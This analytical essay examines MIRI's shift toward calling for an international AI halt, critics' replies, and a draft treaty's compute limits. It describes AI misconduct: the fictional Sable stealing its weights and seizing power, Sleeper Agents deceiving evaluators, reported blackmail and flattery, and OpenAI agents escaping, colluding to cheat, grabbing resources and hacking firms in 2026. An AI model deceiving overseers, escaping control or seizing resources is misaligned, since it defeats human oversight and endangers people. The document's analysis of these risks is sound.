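# MIRI's 2024 change of strategy: from alignment research to an international halt of frontier AI

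## How MIRI moved from alignment research to calling for a halt, 2000 to 2024

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that works to prevent human extinction from advanced artificial intelligence. It was among the first organisations to study alignment, the problem of making an AI system reliably pursue the goals its makers intend. For most of its history, its staff looked for a technical solution. In January 2024 MIRI announced that it no longer expected anyone to find one in time, and that it would give priority to persuading governments to halt the development of the most capable AI by international agreement.

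MIRI worries about artificial superintelligence (ASI), AI that substantially surpasses humans in all capacities. In earlier texts, it mostly used the term "smarter-than-human AI". Fallenstein and Soares (2014), who wrote the institute's first technical agenda, used a definition from the philosopher Nick Bostrom: "smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". MIRI's staff believe that if people build ASI before they know how to align it, they will lose control of it and probably die as a result.

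### From speeding AI up to trying to align it

Eliezer Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins founded MIRI in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. By MIRI's account, they wanted to bring about smarter-than-human AI sooner. They assumed that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. Yudkowsky gave up that assumption after looking into it, and from about 2003 the institute worked on alignment, though nobody used that word for it until a decade later.

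Between about 2006 and 2012, the institute mainly tried to find and gather people who might care. Yudkowsky wrote a long series of blog posts on reasoning, decision theory and AI. These posts grew into LessWrong, the online forum where much of the argument about MIRI still takes place. The institute also co-founded an annual conference, the Singularity Summit.

In 2013 MIRI took its present name and turned to mathematics, in a programme it called Agent Foundations. Standard models of a decision-maker draw a clean line between the agent and its environment, as between a chess player and the board. A real AI would be part of the world it reasons about, smaller than that world, and would have to reason about itself. MIRI's researchers wanted a formal account of how such an agent can reason well. In *2018 Update*, Nate Soares (2018), who then led MIRI, called the purpose of this work "deconfusion",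 meaning getting to where one can think about a topic without accidentally talking nonsense. Soares thought that people who talked about "aiming" a powerful AI at a goal were still in the position of the best mathematicians of 1700, who could not say coherently what happens when you add 8 to infinity. Later mathematicians worked out the concepts, and a student can now learn them.

In 2017 MIRI started another research programme, which involved more engineering. Developers train modern AI systems by gradient descent, which adjusts a huge array of numbers step by step until the system performs well, but nobody has much idea why it does. MIRI hoped to find an entirely different basis for powerful AI, one that people could understand from the start. It recruited software engineers to build test systems and kept the results private by default.

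In MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020), Soares wrote that the programme had "largely failed", in the sense that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope left in it to keep their main efforts there. He could not tell whether MIRI had carried it out badly, the problem was too hard, or the theory was flawed. The cause matters because poor execution at one small institute would be weak evidence that the whole field must fail, and outsiders had little to judge by because MIRI had kept the work private. Soares was already pessimistic about most other groups' proposals, however, and that pessimism did not rest on this failure.

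### What changed in 2023

For two years MIRI's leaders had no plan they believed in. They supported some existing research on a small scale, talked with other researchers and published their bleak views. Yudkowsky wrote in late 2021 that he saw no way out "through hard work alone".

OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022 and GPT-4 in March 2023. The models were more capable than some at MIRI had expected, and those people became more pessimistic. They thought building an AI that could destroy the world might take few new ideas, or none. But the same products also got the public talking about AI, and Yudkowsky took the opportunity.

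On 29 March 2023 TIME published Yudkowsky's article *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down*, in which he explained why he had not signed an open letter released that week. The letter's signatories wanted laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months, which Yudkowsky thought was far too little. He called for an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with no exception for governments or militaries, and for states to track every advanced chip sold. He also wrote that states should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike", even at some risk of nuclear war. A commenter on a copy of the article on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that urging governments to commit to pre-emptive strikes, including against nuclear powers, was the kind of reckless calculation that the community claims to reject. Yudkowsky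 answered in later notes that he had not proposed the first use of nuclear weapons, that every law and treaty ultimately rests on force, and that he was only being open about the possible consequences. He added that he did not expect anyone to adopt the proposal. Gretta Duleba, who helped edit the draft and soon afterwards became MIRI's communications manager, later called the wording about airstrikes a mistake because MIRI had not foreseen how people would take it.

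The article was the most viewed page on TIME's website for a week. The day after it appeared, a reporter quoted Yudkowsky's line that "literally everyone on Earth will die" to President Biden's press secretary. According to the White House's *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Karine Jean-Pierre* (2023), people in the room laughed, and she answered that there was "a comprehensive process in place". In April 2023 the Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit that studies how to communicate such risks, questioned 50 Americans before and after they read the article. Their average estimate of the chance of human extinction rose by about 11 points, the largest rise for any of the seven articles and videos in the study, and their average concern about AI rose by 1.3 on a scale from 0 to 10. The sample was small, and nobody checked whether the effect lasted beyond the sitting.

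On 30 May 2023, hundreds of people signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the danger of human extinction from AI deserves to be "a global priority", on a level with pandemics and nuclear war (Center for AI Safety, *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*, 2023). Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*, counted more than 350 signatories, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The statement helped MIRI, which had argued for two decades that the danger was not science fiction. But it did not call for a halt or any other policy, and three of its signatories ran the companies that MIRI wanted to stop.

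MIRI changed its leadership during the same months. Malo Bourgon became chief executive, on a trial basis from February 2023 and officially in June. He had joined in 2012 and had long run MIRI's daily operations. Soares became president and Yudkowsky chair of the board. When MIRI announced the changes in October, Soares admitted that morale had been low and that he had seen few hopeful paths. He wrote that wider awareness of AI had since opened political possibilities, and that he thought Bourgon was better placed than he was to use them.

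On 6 December 2023, Bourgon was one of sixteen guests at a closed forum on "doomsday scenarios" that Chuck Schumer, the Senate majority leader, held with three colleagues. The other guests named in the U.S. Senate's *Statements From The Eighth Bipartisan Senate Forum On Artificial Intelligence* ranged from Bengio to a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. In *Written statement of MIRI CEO Malo Bourgon to the AI Insight Forum*, Bourgon (2023) told the senators that humanity was "nowhere near" solving alignment and that a solution might take generations of research. He asked for a registry of advanced AI chips, a government office with the power to license frontier AI (the most capable general systems of the day), and a coalition of countries that would not build smarter-than-human AI until scientists agreed it was safe. Schumer opened the forum by asking everyone for their "p(doom)",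 insiders' slang for the probability that AI ends in catastrophe, which Bourgon found heartening. The Washington Examiner's *‘Doomsday’ artificial intelligence* reported that the guests were clearly divided over how large the risk was.

### The update of January 2024

A month later, Bourgon published the new strategy on MIRI's behalf as *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* (MIRI, 2024). He dated the shift to 2023. MIRI's December 2024 status report (MIRI, 2024) gives the same year and traces the first cuts to alignment research to late 2020.

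Bourgon set three objectives. In policy, MIRI would try to raise the probability that the major governments agree to halt progress toward smarter-than-human AI. In communications, it would explain its view of the situation to a broad audience. In research, it would keep funding a range of projects, some on alignment and some in support of the other two objectives. He said policy and communications would probably take priority over research. Communications was meant to support policy by shifting the Overton window, the range of policies that people can discuss in public without others dismissing them as extreme.

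The halt Bourgon described would last indefinitely, until humanity's knowledge, and its justified confidence in that knowledge, had "drastically changed" and developers could keep the systems out of the hands of malicious or careless people. He did not want the halt to be permanent, and wrote that never building superintelligence would be an enormous tragedy. But he gave no test for whether humanity's knowledge had changed enough, and he conceded in a footnote that regulators might struggle to tell when it was safe to go on.

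The same footnotes describe a way round that difficulty. Yudkowsky and Soares believe that humans at their present level of intelligence should not be attempting alignment. They would rather make people more intelligent first, for example by "uploading", which means running a copy of a human brain on a computer, and leave alignment to them. Bourgon wrote that this would lower the risks and make success much easier to recognise. Other MIRI staff have more hope in ordinary research. Several LessWrong readers thought the idea far too slow, since uploading needs brain scanning that nobody can yet do and selecting embryos for intelligence takes generations. If they are right, enhancement could not replace a halt, because there would have to be a halt while it was developed.

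If governments lacked the will to stop, Bourgon wanted them at least to build an "off switch", the legal and technical capacity to shut down a dangerous project, or the whole field, if they later decided to. This requires knowing where the large clusters of AI chips are, having the authority to turn them off, and agreeing with other countries beforehand on how to do it. A politician can support an off switch without believing that AI will kill everyone. Bourgon had in mind a future in which a serious but survivable AI disaster changes people's minds, and he wanted the groundwork to be in place by then.

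### The argument, and what it depends on

Put together from the update and Bourgon's statement to the Senate, the case runs like this:

1. Developers will probably build smarter-than-human AI soon.
2. If they do so before anyone has solved alignment, the most likely outcome is human extinction.
3. Alignment research is very unlikely to succeed before then.
4. An international halt would remove the deadline. Governments will probably not agree to one, but after 2023 this looks less hopeless than it did.
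5. No other known plan has a better chance.
6. So MIRI should put policy, and the communications that support it, ahead of research.

Part of the support offered for the first premise is a poll of MIRI's researchers. In the autumn of 2023, most of them estimated when artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI as capable as a person in every area, would arrive. The median answer was 9 years and the mean was 14.6, pulled up by one person who said 52. These are the guesses of a small group of like-minded people, so the poll is better evidence of what MIRI believed than of when AGI will arrive. It does explain MIRI's urgency, since nine years is a short time to solve a problem that may take generations.

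MIRI's case for policy work was unusually modest. Bourgon wrote that policy efforts "seem very unlikely to save us", and recommended them because everything else looked worse. This compares two small probabilities, and MIRI quantified neither. Suppose, for illustration, that MIRI's policy work raises the chance of survival by one in a thousand, and that the same work on alignment would raise it by one in ten thousand. Policy work is then ten times as effective. It would still be the better choice if MIRI had underrated alignment research fivefold, but not if MIRI had underrated it twentyfold or overrated its own political prospects twentyfold. Nobody has a track record in estimating such probabilities, so an error of that size would not be surprising.

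The two possible errors have different consequences, however. If alignment is easier than MIRI thinks, a halt could still be worth having. Wei Dai, a long-standing participant in these debates who thinks MIRI overconfident, put the chance of doom from failed alignment at about one half, and considered that more than enough to justify something like a pause. But easier alignment would undermine premise 5, and with it the decision to move people away from research. A MIRI staff member accepted part of this in reply, writing that without the premise that alignment will come too late he would be "much less gung-ho about government intervention".

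MIRI's political hope may have been misplaced. The evidence for it was a widely read article, a one-sentence statement signed by famous people, and a polite hearing in the Senate. These showed that people were paying attention, but not that any government would make the sacrifices a halt would require or trust a rival to keep one. If no government ever does, MIRI will have given up some research for nothing. MIRI would consider that a small loss because it expected little from the research, but anyone more hopeful about alignment would consider it a large one.

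### Dissent inside MIRI and the first critics

Bourgon's update included an objection from Lisa Thiergart (named there as "Lisa"), whom MIRI had hired in 2023 to manage its research. She agreed that a push on policy and communications could help in the short term. Beyond that, she thought research was what MIRI did better than others, and she wanted more of it, aimed at questions that regulators need answered, such as which measurements a safety standard should use. She also expected more from convincing scientific advisers and decision-makers at the AI companies with solid technical results than from taking philosophical arguments to the public. She did not count on much regulation in the next one to three years.

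MIRI partly accommodated her but kept its priorities in the same order. Harlan Stewart, who edits its newsletter, announced a new technical AI governance team that would examine existing safety proposals and advise policymakers. The team began with two researchers, Thiergart and Peter Barnett, and was to grow to five to eight people by the end of 2024.

Outside critics mostly attacked premise 3. One LessWrong reader thought that people might solve alignment within ten years, perhaps much sooner. By this reader's count only ten to twenty people had ever tried an original line of attack, and many of them shared the same basic assumptions. Physicists in the late nineteenth century spent decades looking for the ether because they were committed to the wrong concepts, and then Einstein changed the picture in a few years. A field can look stuck right up to the moment it moves. I find no answer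 to this in MIRI's

 replies beyond a different judgement of the odds.

Wei Dai worried that MIRI would lose credibility if it told everyone that alignment is extremely hard and companies then showed progress, real or only apparent. The public would stop listening, and other groups that wanted a pause would suffer along with MIRI. The staff member who replied thought that MIRI should say what it believes and that people should trust it less if it turned out wrong. He added that politicians did not need to accept MIRI's full pessimism, since they could check for themselves that the problem was unsolved and that the experts had no agreed solution.

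Others worried about the effect on researchers. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum predicted that MIRI would gain little political influence but would talk people out of technical work. Another, on LessWrong, wrote that MIRI had already demoralised many young people who might have solved the problem. The best reply came from a reader who also found the news demoralising but argued that people should do what they think works, and should not feign hope to keep others working. That settles whether MIRI should be honest but not whether the damage was real, and nobody in these discussions offered figures on how many researchers left the field or never entered it.

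### Telling people plainly

On 29 May 2024, Duleba set out how MIRI planned to persuade people in *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy* (MIRI, 2024), which stated the objective as "Shut it Down". She argued that politicians trade and compromise, which would leave a bill meant to stop superintelligence too weak to matter. She concluded that they will pass and enforce adequate laws "if and only if" they understand that misaligned superintelligence would kill everyone, including their own children.

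The "only if" is plausible for a measure this costly, but the "if" is harder to believe. Yudkowsky himself wrote in TIME that many AI researchers already expect a catastrophe but carry on because they think others would continue without them. Governments, unlike employees, can bind one another by treaty, but each would still have to believe that its rivals were stopping too.

The main audience was policymakers and their staff. Duleba also wanted to reach the advisers they listen to, especially those with national security experience, and the voters they answer to. She rejected advice to be diplomatic and save her credibility. She argued that plenty of organisations were already doing that, some of them staffed by people who privately agreed with MIRI, and that a watered-down message would not produce drastic action. She accepted that MIRI might lose some invitations. MIRI planned a new website,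 a short book for general readers and a detailed online companion. It would leave it to others to protest and to demonstrate frightening AI abilities, and it hoped to find a spokesperson other than Yudkowsky.

Duleba also wanted technical readers, partly so that they would hold MIRI to a high standard, and some of the first were critical. One put the chance of extinction from AI this century below 20 percent, against the more than 80 percent he attributed to several people at MIRI. He complained that they made no predictions about the years before the disaster that anyone could use to check their theory. A defender pointed out that scientists can forecast the climate of 2100 without knowing next month's weather, to which the reply was that they also forecast the climate of 2040. Another critic recalled that Yudkowsky had once expected a small group to write the decisive program, and had mocked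 the neural networks that produced today's AI. These objections hurt a strategy of plain speaking more than they would hurt a quieter one, because plain speaking asks the public to trust MIRI's judgement on a question few people can assess for themselves.

US law also limited how much of its budget MIRI could spend on influencing legislation, because MIRI is a charity under section 501(c)(3) of the tax code. Duleba had explained in 2023 that salaried staff time counts towards the limit, and that MIRI was therefore unlikely to set up a policy division. A reader suggested founding a sister organisation under section 501(c)(4), which allows far more lobbying. MIRI chose to advise groups that were freer to lobby, including the Center for AI Policy, and to put most of its own effort into making its case to the public.

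## The case that alignment will not be solved in time, as put to the public in 2025

The website and book that Duleba had planned both appeared in 2025. MIRI published *The Problem*, a long essay, on its site in February. Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) reposted it on LessWrong in August under six names, including those of Yudkowsky, Soares and Duleba. On 16 September Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book for general readers with a large online supplement.

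In both texts MIRI's writers argue that superintelligence built soon would kill everyone and that alignment research will not prevent it, the two premises that outsiders doubt most. MIRI's research leaders put the chance of extinction at "upward of 90%" unless governments act aggressively and soon. Yudkowsky and Soares instead say that everyone will die if anyone builds superintelligence "using anything remotely like current techniques", and they spend little time on when that might happen. The writers also had an interest in being heard, because MIRI had centred its work that year on the book and was trying that winter to raise $6 million in its first fundraiser in six years (MIRI, 2025).

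### The argument

MIRI starts from the claim that AI will not stop at the human level. In the board game Go, programs went within a year from never beating the weakest human professionals to never losing to the strongest, and MIRI expects something similar in science and engineering. Transistors can switch at least ten million times faster than neurons can fire. Engineers can give an AI ten times the computing power by connecting ten times as many chips, whereas evolution could not enlarge the human brain much without a wider birth canal. An AI that does AI research can also improve its own successors. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) recounts the book's comparison with aeroplanes, nuclear weapons and rockets, which seemed out of reach until someone built them. The critics discussed below mostly accept that AI will pass the human level, but argue about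 how fast.

MIRI then argues that a highly capable system will pursue goals, with or without emotions. Stockfish, the top chess program, plays to win and changes its tactics when an opponent interferes. Yudkowsky and Soares call this "wanting" to win, and they think that training a machine to succeed also trains it to want in this sense. Long projects need the same persistence, and companies are building agents that have it because customers will pay for them. Such a system would treat people who might switch it off or change its goals as obstacles. Stockfish, however, does nothing to stop its user from closing the program, because it calculates only chess moves. The analogy shows that a machine can pursue a goal without feelings, but the danger requires a system that also plans about the outside world, including the people who run it.

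Yudkowsky and Soares argue that developers cannot simply choose these goals, because they grow AI systems rather than craft them. Gradient descent sets a system's billions of numbers, called weights, and the engineers understand the result about as well as parents understand what their baby's DNA will do. Training rewards behaviour, and many different goals could produce the same good behaviour. Their main analogy is evolution, which selected humans for reproduction and left them with a taste for sugar and fat. That taste once led people to good food, but now it also leads them to ice cream. MIRI distinguishes picking a safe goal (outer alignment) from getting any particular goal into the system (inner alignment), and thinks developers are still far from managing the second. *The Problem* adds that teaching a tiger not to eat people does not make it care whether they live.

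MIRI thinks a superintelligence with other goals would kill people without hating them. It could use the matter and energy they depend on, and it might want to prevent them from building a rival. Some economists' reasoning suggests that even a far superior party gains by trading with a weaker one. MIRI answers that people stopped "trading" with horses once they had cars, and turned the surplus horses into glue. To explain why it thinks the AI could win, MIRI asks readers to imagine a small nation of brilliant scientists who think ten thousand times faster than we do. They would get through nearly two centuries of thought a week, although MIRI grants that experiments would slow them down. The book compares the conflict to a cavalry regiment of 1825 facing a modern army. Three of its chapters follow a fictional AI, Sable, that steals a copy of its own weights, starts a pandemic and finally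 covers the Earth with power plants.

Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that nobody could correct the first serious failure. They divide history into the time before an AI could kill everyone or resist changes to its goals if it tried, and the time after. Engineers can test their ideas only before that point, but the ideas have to work on the first try after it. They compare this problem to three kinds of engineering. Faults in a space probe often show up only after launch, when nobody can reach it. A nuclear reaction can run away faster than its operators can respond. Computer security has to hold against an intelligent adversary, which in this case may be the AI itself.

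MIRI's conclusion that research will come too late rests mainly on its claim that engineers cannot make superintelligence safe by trial and error. They have made most technologies safe by failing repeatedly and fixing what broke. If they could do that with superintelligence, opaque systems and unintended goals would probably cause accidents that engineers could then fix. Without trial and error, they would need to understand the problem thoroughly in advance, and MIRI still thinks that could take generations. It doubts that a well-funded crash programme would help, because too few people can recognise a sound solution. It also thinks the companies are not serious, and points out that OpenAI disbanded its team for aligning superintelligence ten months after announcing it.

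MIRI would be moderately surprised if AI more capable than any human were still two decades away. Soares was gloomier by October 2026, when he thought it more likely than not that humanity had less than ten years left (Gioino 2026, *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn’t added to his 401(k) in a decade*). The deadline is a forecast that can be checked as time passes. The estimate that solving alignment would take generations is harder to assess, because it rests on MIRI's own two decades of work and not on a calculation. The analogies don't establish how long the careful route would take.

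The blogger Scott Alexander puts the case more loosely in a summary quoted in I'd Rather Be Writing's *Book review*. He says developers have been adding "superficial tendencies towards compliance" and trusting that AI is too dumb for mistakes to matter. AI may one day be smarter than people, and then it may replace them, as people replaced chimps. This version is easier to accept because Alexander claims only that these things may happen. That justifies a good deal of caution, but not a probability above 90 percent that they will. Alexander recommended the book to general readers, though he was much less certain of its main premise.

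### Whether there is evidence for it

The harshest reply came from Mechanize, an AI company that a halt could put out of business. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, by Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), begins: "Our critics tell us that our work will destroy the world." (This is Matthew Barnett, not the Peter Barnett who works at MIRI.) They observed that the book's chapter on misalignment has an 800-word dialogue between two aliens and more than 1,400 words about an invented AI company, but almost no research on real systems.

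In the online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares also list six kinds of misbehaviour as signs of "alien drives", among them Claude Opus 4's blackmail, Grok calling itself "MechaHitler", and ChatGPT's flattery of its users after an update. Barnett and colleagues answered that blackmail, antisemitism and flattery are thoroughly human, and also rare in AI. They asked what could count against the theory. If developers trained a model to seem friendly, Yudkowsky and Soares treat its friendliness as very weak evidence about its goals. But a colleague who brings cookies to the office could be planning to poison everyone, and nobody takes that possibility seriously without a specific reason.

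They also object to the evolution analogy, because natural selection can act only on the genome, which contains nothing that a person learns in life, while gradient descent adjusts every number in the network directly. They think upbringing is a closer parallel, since someone raised where everybody considers lending at interest immoral will very probably agree. On this view, developers do mostly get what they train for.

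S.K., a LessWrong user who reprinted the essay with answers between its paragraphs, replied that upbringing has never had much success in preventing extramarital sex. S.K. also pointed to the fascination with spirals that GPT-4o and some Claude models have shown, which is hard to trace to any human motive. Whether the drives are alien matters less than this exchange suggests, because a superintelligent person with ordinary selfish motives would also be dangerous. The difference between gradient descent and evolution matters more, and MIRI concedes part of it, writing that deep learning is "much less random than natural selection". Finer control should make a model's behaviour more predictable in situations like those in its training, but it helps less in predicting behaviour in a situation that no training could include, such as a real opportunity to seize power.

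The charge that MIRI's theory is unfalsifiable is half right. The theory correctly predicted, against people who thought AI would remain a passive tool, that developers would build agents that plan and act. But it makes hardly any predictions that distinguish it from the view that developers can control such agents. The two camps disagree about what happens once an AI could win against humans, and nobody can observe that yet. The optimists' theory has the same defect, because no one has seen today's methods work on such an AI either. The charge therefore does not show that MIRI is wrong, but it does make a figure of 90 percent hard to defend, because the evidence so far does not favor MIRI's theory over its closest rivals, and the confidence has to come almost entirely from the reasoning.

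### Whether people could correct their mistakes

Barnett and colleagues also see no reason for a sharp line between the time before AIs could take over the world and the time after. They write that OpenAI made its models far more controllable from GPT-1 to GPT-5 by releasing them, watching what went wrong and fixing it. They compare future AIs to Microsoft, which nobody can switch off like a tool but which cannot take over the world. They argue that AIs would spend time in that middle range, where people could still observe problems and fix them.

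Collier made a related criticism in *More Was Possible*, her September 2025 review for the magazine Asterisk, from a position much closer to MIRI's. She worries about superintelligence and, like Yudkowsky and Soares, calls herself a rationalist. She thinks the book's argument depends on a "fast takeoff", a rapid and sharp jump from subhuman to superhuman ability on most tasks, which the book covers in two sentences. Yudkowsky once predicted that AI would pass from the level of a village idiot to that of Einstein in almost no time, but it has spent plenty of time in between. She also noted that he had reached the same conclusion in 2006, when he assumed that programmers would design AI by hand. If so, his conclusion cannot depend much on the fact that developers now grow AI.

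Yudkowsky told Collier that his arguments do not depend on a fast takeoff. In the supplement, he and Soares compare AIs to enslaved dragons, which will kill their owners once mature, however slowly they grow. The analogy settles little, though there is a real argument behind it. Gradual progress would still remove part of the problem. If each model differs only a little from the last, the final model unable to take over will closely resemble the first one able to, so methods that worked on the former have a fair chance of working on the latter. A commenter on *A non-review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* compared this to the way a machine built in America usually works in Australia.

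But however small the steps are, the later model has a real chance of winning if it rebels. A model that had behaved well only because rebellion would fail could then stop, and its earlier record would have given no sign of this. MIRI compares testing before that point to judging whether someone would abuse power by watching them play a board game. The best evidence beforehand would be how AIs behave when they get smaller chances to break the rules, especially when they do not think anyone is watching.

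Kraus suggests that the best reason for optimism may be that people could use AI to do alignment research. He is a journalist on a Tarbell fellowship who used to work at the Center for AI Policy, one of the groups MIRI had advised, so he has no obvious motive to play down the danger. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that AI may help people see problems inside a model without helping them fix those problems. They think an AI able to discover a solution by itself would already be too dangerous to trust, and that people "simply can't tell" which proposed solutions are right. Kraus finds that last claim rather bold, and it is too strong, because if nobody could tell good alignment work from bad, human researchers would be stuck too, however many generations they had. A long halt would help, as MIRI hopes, only if people can learn to judge such work, so MIRI also needs to explain why they could not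 learn in time to use an AI's help.

### Whether a hostile AI would win

People might survive even if alignment is as hard as MIRI thinks. Kraus pointed out that Sable gets past one obstacle after another, and that people could strengthen each one. Companies could protect their models' weights better, laboratories could make it harder to start a pandemic, and cheap AI monitors could read everything a more capable system writes. By the time anyone builds a superintelligence, there may also be billions of other capable AIs that would oppose a takeover. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that people would not know how to keep those AIs on their side, and that the AIs might cooperate with one another and leave humans out. MIRI adds that a superintelligence could prepare many attacks at once and would need only one to work. That reply is strong if the AI is the superintelligence MIRI describes, but weaker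 if it is only somewhat more capable than people, as Kraus expects the first such AIs to be.

Kraus also thought the world in the story was too passive. Sable's makers do no real safety testing, there are no meaningful regulations, and intelligence agencies blame Sable's cyberattacks on human hackers. He expected that visible trouble on the way to superintelligence would alarm people and lead governments to act. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that "[h]umanity isn't great at responding to shocks", a claim Kraus thought would need its own book to defend.

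Kraus still did not conclude that it was safe to go ahead. He wrote that even a small chance of extinction is arguably too high. Wei Dai, who also thought MIRI overconfident, had defended a pause on similar grounds.

### What happened in 2026

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026), published on the book's first anniversary, reviewed a year that had tested some of these arguments. By their account, AI agents started breaking loose inside OpenAI in May and soon reached the internet. Groups of them coordinated to cheat on tasks and acquire resources, and in July they began hacking other companies. OpenAI was not open about this until the end of July, and then only partly. *OpenAI's agents traced as the power to check spreads* (Linford, 2026) reported in September that independent researchers had traced hundreds of malicious packages in RubyGems,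 a public software registry, to OpenAI's testing agents, which had uploaded them in May. OpenAI had not disclosed the uploads.

These incidents fit MIRI's prediction that goal-directed systems will treat restrictions as obstacles and look for resources. They do not show that the agents had alien purposes, since one would also expect cheating from a system trained to score well on tasks. Nor do they show that a more capable AI would want to kill anyone. They offer mixed evidence on Kraus's question. Unlike the intelligence agencies in Sable's story, outsiders worked out that AI was responsible, but in the RubyGems case it took them about four months.

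Yudkowsky and colleagues also describe something close to the early warning that Kraus expected. They wrote that by March Anthropic had "stumbled upon" its model Mythos's ability to hack at the level of a nation state. In April the company announced Project Glasswing, an attempt to prevent a computer security crisis. Unlike Sable's makers, Anthropic found a dangerous ability and acted on it. But if it found the ability by accident, that supports MIRI's complaint that companies can hardly predict what their next model will be able to do.

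The summer's incidents matter more for the hope that AI can help with alignment, because agents that cheat together on other tasks might also cheat on alignment research. In *The Problem* MIRI had already pointed to Anthropic's "Sleeper Agents" paper of January 2024, in which an AI given secret instructions in training kept them secret during evaluations and worked out, rather badly, when to lie to its evaluators. The researchers had planted those instructions, so the result shows that an AI can deceive the people testing it but is little evidence of how often one would start doing so by itself. Bad alignment research might also leave nothing as easy to trace as a malicious package. Kraus's hope depends on people being able to tell a sound proposal from a bad one, which Yudkowsky and Soares think they could not do.

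## What an international halt would require: MIRI's draft agreement of November 2025

In 2024 MIRI called for a halt without specifying what governments would have to ban or how they would detect violations. Its Technical Governance Team took on those questions. In May 2025 two team members, Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher, published *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), a list of about 400 research questions arranged around four ways the world might respond to advanced AI. They wrote on behalf of the team, not MIRI as a whole.

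In the scenario they call Off Switch and Halt, countries build the off switch that Bourgon had proposed and later use it to halt frontier AI, perhaps for decades. In a US National Project, the American government races to get so far ahead that it can control AI worldwide. Light-Touch is roughly the present, with private companies in charge. Under Threat of Sabotage, the great powers hold AI back by threatening to wreck each other's projects. Barnett and Scher rated the danger in each:

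| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Bad lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Low | Low | Low | Mid |
| US National Project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch | High | High | Mid | Mid |
| Threat of Sabotage | Mid | Low | High | Mid |

"Lock-in" means a lasting bad order, such as a stable global dictatorship. MIRI found only the halt acceptable. It expects that companies, if left alone, would race each other and lose their models to foreign spies. A national project would have to keep its lead, avoid a war and align a superintelligence quickly. Sabotage keeps the peace only while countries can see and reach each other's projects, which is easier when training takes many thousands of chips.

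The ratings are the two researchers' own judgement, and they favour the halt because the top row assumes that it works. The chance that it fails appears only in a separate list of drawbacks, as "difficult to implement". A halt that one country secretly broke would have ratings closer to those in the rows below.

In their September 2025 book, Yudkowsky and Soares proposed making it illegal to keep more than eight of the most advanced AI chips of 2024 outside international monitoring. They picked a low number because nobody knows how many chips it takes to build something fatal. They also wanted to outlaw publishing research into more powerful and efficient AI techniques.

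### The coalition and its limits on training

Two months later, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) turned these demands into a draft treaty of fifteen articles. Many of its mechanisms come from arms control, especially the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention. Scher and colleagues called their numbers best guesses.

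The United States and China would lead as the first members of an Executive Council that acts only by consensus. Under the Council, a Coalition Technical Body would track chips, inspect sites and update the technical limits. In an emergency, its Director-General could change those limits immediately for thirty days, after which the Council would have to agree to the change. The drafters estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If only those two countries stopped and nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next competitor would probably need a couple of years to catch up.

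The main limits apply to the number of FLOP, or single arithmetic operations, that developers use to train a model. Anyone could train with up to 10^22 FLOP without permission. Above that, developers would have to hand over their code and show inspectors their data, and American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve in writing. Nobody could train above 10^24 FLOP unless the Technical Body made an exception for something like medical technology or self-driving cars. People could keep using existing models but could not train them further with more than 10^23 FLOP.

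The drafters would rather have limited what an AI can do, but nobody can measure that until training is over, which may be too late. They limited training compute instead because developers can estimate FLOP beforehand. The limit of 10^24 FLOP is low. A run of that size costs about a million dollars, and DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times as much compute. In *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*, the MIRI team conceded that it was "taking a gamble" that 10^24 FLOP is too little for superintelligence. It compared the situation to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where the sensible thing is to brake.

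### A worked example

A common rule of thumb estimates training compute as 6 × parameters × tokens. Parameters are the model's weights, and tokens are the fragments of text it learns from. A model with 70 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens, needs

6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

That is slightly more compute than OpenAI used for gpt-oss-120B, a model it released openly in 2025, and much less than that year's largest training runs used. But it is 6.3 times the draft's threshold for banning training and 630 times its threshold for monitoring. To comply with the draft, the developer would have to cut the training text to about 2.4 trillion tokens.

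Someone might try the run in secret. The largest cluster that the draft leaves unmonitored has the power of 16 H100s, a common AI chip made by NVIDIA. An H100 performs 989 trillion operations a second at 16-bit precision and about twice as many at 8-bit. Assume 8-bit precision and 50 percent utilisation, which the drafters call realistic but optimistic. Sixteen chips then manage about 1.6 × 10^16 FLOP a second, and the run would take them 12.6 years. The same arithmetic gives the time to reach each limit, here also for the eight chips in Yudkowsky and Soares's book:

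| Limit | What the draft forbids above it | 16 H100s | 8 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP | Training without approval and monitoring | 7.3 days | 14.6 days |
| 10^23 FLOP | Further training of models that predate the agreement | 73 days | 146 days |
| 10^24 FLOP | All training | 2 years | 4 years |

Every figure doubles at 16-bit precision. Someone with an unmonitored cluster could download an existing model and train it past the legal limit in 73 days, and a crime is much easier to sustain for that long than for two years. MIRI admits that clusters as small as 16 chips probably can't be monitored reliably, and says the threshold might have to drop to eight.

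### Finding the chips and watching them

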